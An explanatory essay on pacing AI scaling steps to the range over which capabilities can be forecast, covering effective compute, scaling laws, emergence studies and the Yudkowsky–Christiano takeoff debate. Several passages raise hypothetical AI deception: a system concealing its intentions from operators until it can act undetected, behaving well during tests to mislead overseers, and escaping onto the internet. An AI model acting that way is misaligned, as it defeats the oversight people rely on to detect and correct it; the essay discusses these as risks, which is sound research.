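# Matching the pace of AI scaling to how far ahead capabilities can be predicted

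## Training runs, scaling laws and what it means to predict a capability

Companies improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely by training each generation with more computation than the last. The developer decides how big each increase will be, but until training is over it can only estimate what the model will be able to do. Some properties change so regularly with scale that researchers forecast them from small trial runs, while others have surprised the whole field. One proposal in AI governance would make the size of each increase depend on how far ahead the developer can forecast what its models will be able to do.

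### Training and effective compute

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and holds that most other techniques harness the intelligence it produces. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as honest and helpful assistants, among other things. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka,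 2026) roughly divides the work by saying that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it get at that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a job.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10^11 parameters trained on 10^13 tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. *Trends in AI*, a page by the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This growth comes from more chips, better chips and longer runs. Longer runs may soon stop contributing, since Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and that the largest runs will reach that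 length around 2027. The trend is also less smooth for any one company. For example, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

Algorithmic progress is the fall, over time, in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, through better methods or better data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a third of the compute that the old one did, a run of 10^26 operations with the new method counts as 3 × 10^26 operations of effective compute.

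How fast efficiency improves is much less certain than how fast compute grows. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a little under 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that result alongside two other estimates, of 3x and 4x, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x. Other estimates fall well outside that range. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on whichever model reaches an existing level of capability with the least compute. The estimates therefore differ partly because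 they measure different things.

Anson Ho reviewed this literature in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. That guess includes post-training, for which there is very little public data. Combined with 5x annual growth in training compute, it implies that effective compute grows about 50x a year, with a range of 10x to 250x. Across that range, effective compute quadruples in three to seven months.

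Multiplying a run's compute by the efficiency gain from a new method gives only a rough measure of effective compute, because the gain can depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, so the results don't give a multiplier for today's largest runs. But they do show that a developer that measures an improvement on small runs and applies the same multiplier to a large one may misjudge the large run's effective compute.

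### Loss and the form of a scaling law

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, which is text the developer kept out of training. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, then gives "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these (invented) probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, 1.07, is the loss. A better model that gives "chocolate" 0.2 and the other words the same probabilities has a loss of 0.84. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The first model's perplexity is about 2.9, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

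The losses of real models fall in a narrow range. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities for the correct token of 37%, 40% and at least 45%. OpenAI measured the losses on text from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR. The same model would have a different loss on different text or with a different tokenizer, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns against comparing scores between companies.

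Within one family of models, loss falls along a regular curve as compute grows. A scaling law is an equation fitted to that curve. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since some of any text is unpredictable: no reader can be sure that the next word is "chocolate". A fixes how much removable loss there is at a given starting scale, and the exponent b fixes how quickly more compute removes it. Subtracting E and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log(L − E) = log A − b·log C. A developer can train a series of small models, draw the line through their losses and extend it to the size of the run it is planning.

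As an invented example, suppose E = 0.5, A = 0.5 and b = 0.05, with compute measured in units of the largest trial run, so that C = 1 for that run. The formula gives a loss of 1.000 for the trial run, 0.967 with four times the compute and 0.897 with a hundred times. Multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above E, so each further reduction of the same size takes more compute.

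The trial runs rarely determine E precisely. Suppose a second researcher assumes that E is zero and chooses the other constants so that the curve has the same height and slope at the trial run. The two curves then differ by less than 0.001 at four times the compute, by 0.006 at a hundred times and by 0.021 at ten thousand times. For comparison, the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 0.08 by OpenAI's figures. Trial runs that cannot distinguish two curves at nearby levels of compute can therefore leave a sizeable gap between them further out, even if the law holds perfectly. The law may not hold, though. A and b are specific to one recipe of architecture, data and training method, so a developer that changes the recipe between the trial runs and the large one is extrapolating from the wrong curve.

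### What there is to predict

Loss is the easiest property of a model to forecast, because every model has one, researchers measure it the same way at every size, and it averages over so many tokens that random variation has little effect. But it is only an indirect measure of what people want to know, which is what the model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes that scaling laws let companies and regulators roughly predict what a training run will produce, but that the relationships between scale, benchmarks and the real world are inexact.

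A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model gets right, is harder. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build this into the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. In their model,

score = σ(a·(M − D))

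where M is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, a is how steeply scores rise on it, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which runs from 0 to 1. When M equals D the score is 50%. With a = 1, a model four units short of the difficulty scores 1.8% and a model three units short scores 4.7%, yet the same one-unit gain across the middle of the curve lifts the score from 38% to 62%. While every existing model is still on the flat part, the data hold almost no information about where the steep part begins. Ho and colleagues run into this themselves: they suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, since few models have yet done well on them.

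Post-training adds a second gap between loss and score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found a similar gap in open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are public. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight reasoning models overall, and a forecaster who knew the loss exactly would have missed that improvement. The link can also fail within pretraining. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that loss generally predicts performance on tasks but can fail to do so when the task material differs from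 what the model trained on.

Most people who worry about a new model care about real-world abilities, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. To predict these, a forecaster needs both a benchmark score and a rule for converting scores into results outside the test. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of useful work. They also note that scores depend on the prompt, the surrounding software and the computation the model may use while answering, all of which can differ in deployment. They offer one conversion, from their capability scale to "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. The fit is good (R² = 0.85), but the relationship is exponential, so an error of 0.2 on the capability scale, about the spread among the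 ten best models when they wrote, doubles or halves the predicted time horizon. Time horizon is also still measured on test tasks. If no smaller model has an ability at all, a developer has no real cases from which to fit a conversion.

Predicting an ability that nobody has thought to test for is a different problem from predicting when a known ability will emerge, though discussions of emergence often confuse the two. Under the definition that Berti and colleagues identify as the most widely used, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On a graph, performance stays near chance and then climbs. Drawing that graph requires a test, so a developer watching for a known emergent ability at least knows what to measure. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, there are no scores to extrapolate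 from. Nobody set out to train models to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, but they came to do so through next-token prediction alone. When OpenAI published its losses, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that no one had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on the scale. For untested abilities, the nearest thing to a forecast is a base rate of how often earlier increases in scale of similar size brought something that the tests had missed.

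### Step size and forecast range

Step size is the ratio of a new model's effective compute to that of the last model the developer has fully evaluated. If that model took 10^26 operations and the new run will use 2 × 10^26 with a method twice as efficient, the step size is 4x. Because effective compute includes improvements in method, a company that kept its hardware budget flat for a year but adopted every such improvement would still take a step of between 2x and 50x, on Ho's interval. The company's researchers could narrow that interval a good deal with internal experiments, but outsiders mostly could not.

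Forecast range is the largest step over which a developer can predict a named capability within a stated error. A developer therefore has a separate forecast range for each capability and permitted error. For example, it might be able to predict loss to within 0.01 over a step of 100x and a coding score to within five points over 10x, but be unable to predict success at real network intrusions over any useful step. These figures are illustrative; measured errors come from experiments on predicting large models from small ones. Allowing a larger error lengthens the range, so a figure for the range is hard to interpret unless the error is given too. An ability that nobody has thought of has no forecast range, because the definition requires a named capability.

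In these terms the proposal is that a developer's step size should never exceed its forecast range for the capabilities that bear on safety.

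## The argument for tying the size of a step to the range of the forecast

Limiting the size of each scaling step to the range of the forecast is meant to let developers anticipate dangerous capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger safeguards than its predecessors had.

1. Safeguards take time to prepare, so a developer that wants them ready when a model crosses a capability threshold has to foresee the crossing.
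2. The error in a forecast of a model's capabilities grows with the size of the step.
3. The larger the step, therefore, the greater the chance that the new model crosses a threshold that the developer expected it to stay below.
4. A developer or a government can decide how large a chance of this it will tolerate.
5. So the developer should take no step larger than the one at which the chance of an unforeseen crossing reaches the tolerated level. It should then test the new model and work out the next limit from the result.

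If the limit leaves no room for a useful step, the developer waits until the safeguards are ready.

Few people dispute that safeguards take time. For Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, the basic case for restraint is that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's models will be safe. Automated safety research would shorten the wait, but he thinks the amount of time would still matter even if AI systems did most of the work.

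Forecast error grows with the length of the step for two reasons. Curves that agree near the trial runs separate further out, as the two invented loss curves in the previous section did. A longer step also gives the developer more time to change its methods. Even a trend that has been smooth for years can change. Cotra and Denain found that loss on OpenAI's test data has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

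The argument also depends on the developer being able to wait. A company ahead of its competitors can slow down without losing its place, but only while its lead lasts. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with invented odds for two rival countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing looks better than waiting if the rival is going to rush, but it raises the danger from 10% to 50% if the rival holds back. A step limit is therefore much easier to keep when competitors keep one too.

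### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer's latest model scores 80 on a test of some dangerous ability, and the threshold is 100. The developer expects the score to rise by 3 points with each doubling of effective compute, with a forecast error (standard deviation) of 2 points per doubling. The developer will tolerate a 1% chance of crossing the threshold unexpectedly.

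In a normal distribution, 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The largest permitted step, d doublings, is therefore the one at which the expected gain plus 2.33 standard deviations uses up the 20 points that remain:

3d + 2.33·2d = 20

This gives d ≈ 2.6 doublings, or a step of about 6x. If effective compute grows 50x a year, as Ho's best guess implies, that step is five and a half months of progress. A developer that looked only at the expected gain would calculate that it had 6.7 doublings left, or about 100x, but a step that large would have an even chance of crossing the threshold.

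The permitted step shrinks as the threshold gets closer. If the 6x model scores 87.8, as expected, the next step can be about 3x and the one after that about 2x. Each of the three steps carries a 1% risk, so together they carry about 3%. A developer that wants to limit the total risk has to set a lower limit for each step.

The developer may also be wrong about the model it already has. Suppose that the score of 80 has an independent error of 4 points (evaluators have several reasons to expect errors in today's measurements). Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the equation becomes

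3d + 2.33·√((2d)² + 4²) = 20

and the answer falls to about 2.1 doublings, or 4.4x. Unlike the forecast error, the measurement error doesn't shrink when the developer takes a smaller step. Once the measured score passes about 90.7, it uses up the whole margin by itself, and the rule permits no further scaling until the developer has either a better test or the safeguards.

The result also depends on how the forecast error grows. If a developer is unsure of the trend's slope, the error grows in proportion to the number of doublings, because a slope that is too low for one doubling is too low for all of them. If the errors for each doubling are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error grows with the square root of the number of doublings. With no measurement error, the permitted step is then about 13x instead of 6x. A developer would need records of its past forecasts, over steps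 of several sizes, to know which case applies.

### Jumps that arrive at random

In the example, the model's score may rise faster than expected, but it doesn't jump. Suppose instead that each doubling has a fixed chance, p, of causing a sudden jump that carries the model over the threshold, whatever its score was before, and that nothing in earlier models indicates when this will happen. The chance of getting through n doublings without a jump is (1 − p)^n. Dividing them into k equal steps doesn't change this, because ((1 − p)^(n/k))^k = (1 − p)^n. With p = 5%, the chance of a jump somewhere in six doublings is 26%, whether the developer takes one step of 64x or six of 2x.

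A developer could follow the rule exactly here and gain no protection from the jump itself. To keep the risk of each step at 1%, it would have to take steps of about 1.15x. Covering the six doublings would take 31 steps, and the total chance of a jump would still be 26%.

Smaller steps limit the overshoot, which is how far the developer scales past a jump before anyone examines the result. If a jump happens during a single 64x step, the developer scales for another three doublings on average, so the finished model has about eight times the effective compute at which the ability appeared. With 2x steps, the average overshoot is half a doubling. The 64x step also has a 3% chance of containing two or more jumps, which the developer would discover all at once. Testing after every doubling lets the developer find the first jump and stop. This gives it time to respond, although that time may be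 less useful if unused computation and methods build up during the pause and allow a leap afterwards.

The rule's benefit therefore depends on how capabilities grow. If growth is smooth, with a forecast error of only 0.2 points per doubling, the developer in the example can take a 55x step at the same 1% risk. It would lose time and learn little by stopping often.

The rule helps most when growth is partly predictable. Suppose the developer, with its original error of 2 points per doubling, wants to scale by 16x, which is four doublings. In a single step, the expected score is 92 with an error of 8 points, and the chance of crossing the threshold is 16%. If the developer stops halfway, tests the model and finds the expected score of 86, the chance of crossing in the second half is about 2%. If it stops after every doubling and the scores keep matching the forecast, the total chance is below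 0.01%. The total scaling is the same in each case, but each test replaces a forecast score with a measured one before the error grows large.

If jumps are unforecastable, a developer has only two ways to lower the chance that a model crosses the threshold without safeguards. It can stop scaling, or it can keep standing safeguards, which are protections for the next threshold that are in place before every step, whether or not the developer expects to need them. Standing safeguards are expensive when no jump comes, and the developer has to know what kind of ability to guard against. Experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually can help show which of these conditions resembles real training.

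### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Gwern on smooth trends

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, made a case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In September 2021 he and Yudkowsky debated that case and how suddenly AI would transform the world. That question bears directly on how much warning a developer can expect from its previous model.

Christiano's central claim was that before an incredibly intelligent AI arrives, there will probably be a slightly worse one that already has almost as large an effect. He therefore expected world output to double over a full four years before it first doubled in a single year. If he is right, a developer that takes moderate steps will see weaker versions of a dangerous ability before the full one.

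Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that their effects would be proportionate. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical, yet earlier nuclear systems had produced little net power. He imagined an AI system that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. That system does nothing because it would get caught, but a later system that can hide everything acts. The ability to conceal has grown only slightly, and a forecaster might have predicted that growth exactly, but the behaviour has changed completely.

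They also disagreed about the historical record. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, contained little new technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. In a later discussion that included Cotra, Christiano objected that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He asked whether the arrival of neural networks would stand out on a graph of the quality of chess programs over time.

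The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is more useful for pacing. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano attributed this to evolution not selecting for usefulness. He argued that an optimisation process steadily improves what it optimises, while other traits can change very fast. Since AI developers optimise for usefulness, he expected it to grow steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said that a fairly small number of genes had produced a wide range of new abilities, so some small design changes must have that effect, and nobody knew that AI research would not find them. He granted that training very large transformers might follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution had.

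If steady progress comes from optimisation, as Christiano argues, it should be most reliable for the abilities that developers train for and measure, such as writing code. Some of the abilities that safeguards are meant to guard against, such as deceiving an evaluator, would arrive as by-products, which on his account can change quickly. This complicates the rule, because a developer could have a long forecast range for coding and a short one for the capabilities that matter to the rule, even if Christiano is right about AI progress overall.

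The dispute was also about what can be learned from a loss curve. In 2021 a commenter posted a graph of progress on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, and the commenter concluded that it had not been a very shocking advance. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied with an imaginary dialogue between a questioner and a forecaster who extends such lines. The questioner asks at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. The forecaster doesn't know, and also can't say at what size models will start to learn new tasks from a few examples, which ability will come next, or how much money another small reduction in loss will be worth. When asked what the analysis does show about safety, the forecaster can only suggest that the lines go straight.

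Gwern explained a smooth loss curve as the average of hundreds or thousands of S-curves, one for each thing the model learns. Individual abilities can rise abruptly at different points while the average barely moves. The average is then easy to extend but contains little information about any one ability.

In the worked example, Gwern's objection concerns the threshold more than the forecast. The developer knew that danger began at a score of 100. Suppose instead that nobody is sure which score corresponds to real danger, and the threshold has a standard deviation of 10 points around 100. The chance that the existing model, at 80, has already crossed it is 2.3%, which is more than the developer will tolerate, so the developer can take no step at all under the rule. A more accurate forecast of the score would not change this, but better evidence of how scores relate to real-world ability could.

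Defenders of trend lines replied that researchers measure performance on particular tasks as well as loss, and study how the two are related. One example from the thread was a Google chatbot whose perplexity had a nearly linear relationship with human ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were. They added that failing to predict GPT-3's abilities would count heavily against people who trusted trends only if those people had tried. Another participant answered that such predictions would have been so valuable that their absence suggested nobody could make them. Christiano offered to forecast revenue, jobs and benchmark scores. Yudkowsky replied that he cared about milestones, which are often hard to define even after they have happened.

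Another defence was that a smooth trend can be informative without predicting specific outcomes. Nobody could have predicted the iPhone from a graph of transistor density, but anyone who trusted the graph knew that large changes were coming. Similarly, a large predicted fall in loss is a reason to expect new abilities, even if nobody can name them. This supports caution about large scaling steps in general, but it doesn't give a figure for the largest safe step.

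One contributor to the thread pointed out that the size of the step matters because developers increase scale in discrete jumps, and a single jump can take an ability from the bottom of a continuous S-curve to the middle. The contributor argued that this had happened with arithmetic in GPT-3. On the S-curve from the previous section, a developer that covers the last four units below a benchmark's difficulty in one step sees the score rise from 1.8% to 50%. A developer that stops after each unit also sees scores of 4.7%, 12% and 27%, which gives it two or three chances to notice the climb. Some of Yudkowsky's discontinuities might therefore be partly predictable growth that developers measured too rarely, though not his concealment example, in which the system's behaviour changes only at the very end.

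The disagreement about loss continues, although the positions have moved closer. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that basing a limit on it has drawbacks which a complete system would need to address. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Yet *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists "detachment from actionable evaluations" among the difficulties, which is close to Gwern's complaint. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, which pretraining loss does not capture. Gwern therefore seems to have been right that loss alone cannot set the forecast range for a particular danger. Whether direct tests of the danger could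 set it remains open, since the dialogue was aimed at people who extrapolated loss.

### Predicting before training and testing during it

A developer can also find out what a model can do by pausing partway through training to test it. Discussions of sudden progress often don't specify whether a jump happens between one system and the next or during the training of a single system. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* includes a reply from Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, saying that she usually means a jump between systems. She doubted that a jump within one training run would matter unless it made the new system discontinuously better than the previous one. That is reasonable for judging progress from outside, but a developer who sees a jump halfway through a run can stop before the rest of the training.

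The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and tests them. With a fixed set of chips, computation accumulates at a steady rate. If a 100-day run uses eight times the computation of the previous model, with the same methods, it matches the previous model's total after 12.5 days, doubles it after 25 and quadruples it after 50. A developer that wants to test once per doubling therefore pauses three times by day 50 and not again until the end of the run.

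The step limit could then apply to the scaling between tests instead of the total size of the run. The developer in the worked example could plan a run 64 times as large as its last one, as long as it paused at 6x, tested the checkpoint and worked out how far it could go before the next pause. The developer would get much of the protection of small steps without training a separate model for each.

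Checkpoints are harder to test than finished models, however. A checkpoint from pretraining has had no post-training, so testing it directly may miss abilities that the finished model will have. Developers also usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, so a checkpoint from before that stage tends to be weaker than a finished model that used the same amount of computation. The developer can correct for both problems by giving each checkpoint a short version of the remaining training before the test, but this takes more time and computation.

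The larger difference is that a forecast gives the developer time to build safeguards while training continues, whereas a test detects an ability only after the model has it, when a thief could already steal the model's parameters. If the safeguards then take six months to build, the developer has to leave the model unused for that time or use it without them. Testing works best when the developer has already decided how to respond to a bad result.

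*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes warning signs that combine the two approaches. The first is evidence that AI has already made software progress about twice as fast. Forethought acknowledges that this sign would fail if progress sped up very suddenly, because there would be little time between a twofold and a threefold acceleration. The second sign is therefore that AI systems can carry out enough AI research tasks on their own that they might soon make software progress three times as fast. The developer would test for this ability and use the result to forecast the acceleration. If either sign appears, Forethought would have the developer pause unless it has already adopted the protective measures.

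Mid-run tests also depend on the model showing what it can do. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an early system understands just enough to avoid actions that its operators would recognise as bad, and the operators take its good behaviour as a sign of success. A developer that paused ten times while training such a system could get ten reassuring results. Pausing more often would not help unless a test could detect the concealment.

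## Experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually

The benefit of a step limit depends on whether developers can use tests of one model to predict the abilities of the next. Since 2022, researchers have studied this by comparing models of different sizes, scoring the same outputs in different ways and training the same small model many times.

### Jumps in scores and the choice of metric

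*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance but larger ones clearly did. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size below the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. On Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance, with up to about 5 × 10^23 training operations. GPT-3's developers thought the model's design might be the cause, but Google later beat chance with PaLM, which had a similar design and took 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train. Within the PaLM family, the jump came between two models whose training compute differed by a factor of almost nine.

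In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. They examined the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. One requires the whole answer to match the correct one exactly. The other, for multiple-choice questions, requires the model to assign the correct option the highest probability.

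If an answer is correct only when all 50 of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is p^50.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens in 50, on average | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |

If an answer is correct only when all 50 of its tokens are correct, and token errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the share of correct answers from about 0.5% to about 60%. Counting wrong tokens would show steady improvement, while counting correct answers would show almost none and then a sudden jump. A small test exaggerates the effect because it can miss low success rates entirely. At a per-token accuracy of 0.80, only about one answer in 70,000 is correct, and even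 at 0.90, a test of 200 questions has a 36% chance of containing no correct answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers by exact match, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact match but added more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also deliberately created an emergent ability in networks that compress and rebuild images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images rebuilt to within a fixed error rose sharply. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities were artifacts of measurement, but did not rule out that language models can have such abilities.

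Wei and colleagues had warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

### What a smoother metric leaves open

A model usually has to complete a whole task to cause harm. One that gets 49 of the 50 steps of a network intrusion right may achieve nothing, so a partial-credit score is useful to a safety team only if it helps predict when models will get the fiftieth step right. Wei made a similar point about arithmetic in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, noting that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for 37. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact-match scores, but in 2023 had seen no substantial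 evidence that it could. Wei also wrote that some abilities were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic came between about 7 and 13 billion parameters, so a developer that only doubled its model's size each time could still have been surprised.

Accuracy on single steps also doesn't convert to success on whole tasks as simply as p^50 implies. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. At a constant 99% accuracy, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, but the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15. Accuracy per step dropped as the task went on, and dropped further when the researchers inserted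 errors into the record of earlier steps. Inserted errors did not cause this further drop in reasoning models. A forecaster who measured single steps and applied the formula would have overestimated the non-reasoning models and needed a different conversion for the reasoning ones.

A forecaster also needs to know the substitute metric in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs after other researchers had reported the jumps. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that their paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. In addition problems, each correct digit is an obvious way to give partial credit. But for many real tasks, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*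 (2023), people may not know how to break the task into simpler parts until a model has solved it. A developer could then predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it would solve beyond those solved by a model with a tenth of the compute.

Even when the metric is smooth and the right answers are known, scores can be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 multiple-choice benchmarks question by question. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Measuring that probability relative to the other options reduced the share to about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

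This is because the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale too. For example, a larger model might give the correct option a probability of 4% instead of 2%, but give a tempting wrong option 5% instead of 1%. It now gets the question wrong even though its probability for the correct option has doubled. The Brier score, a continuous measure of the squared error in a model's probabilities, made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper but did not restore predictability here.

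Some jumps remain even when answers get partial credit. Wei gave the example of converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself bends sharply away from its earlier trend. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that jumps also persist in single-step tasks and under continuous metrics.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of size or compute. Size can be misleading, since Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, after training on more and better-filtered text. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text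 and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had similar scores, whatever their size.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start of training. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose gradually. The researchers rescored the exam questions with continuous metrics and found the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the loss reached that threshold, but was no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%.

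A developer that knew the loss threshold for an ability could use a loss forecast to estimate when the ability would begin to appear. But it would have to learn the threshold from a model that had already crossed it. It also couldn't reuse the figure of 2.2, because the losses of models trained on different text aren't directly comparable. Du and colleagues add that further training on instructions can improve scores on tasks such as MMLU, and that larger models may not show any new thresholds.

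### Training runs that differ only by chance

Scaling graphs usually show one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. Two runs with the same size, data and settings can differ in their random seed, which determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

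Average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model size as more of the runs succeeded, while the most common result jumped. A researcher with one run per size could therefore have seen a gradual or a sudden rise, depending on the random seeds. The average can also be far from every run's score. If 30% of runs score 90 and the rest score 5, for example, the average is 30.5. The first successful runs appeared well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

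Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies of the version with 0.5 billion parameters, reset some of the final layers in each to random values, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies stayed near 0% on the benchmark while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The two groups also appeared in the loss on the questions, although training loss formed a single smooth cluster. Copies of the version with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or higher. Resetting a few layers only roughly imitates independent training, and the groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned the multiple-choice format. The experiment is therefore better evidence that averages can mislead than that frontier models vary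 this much.

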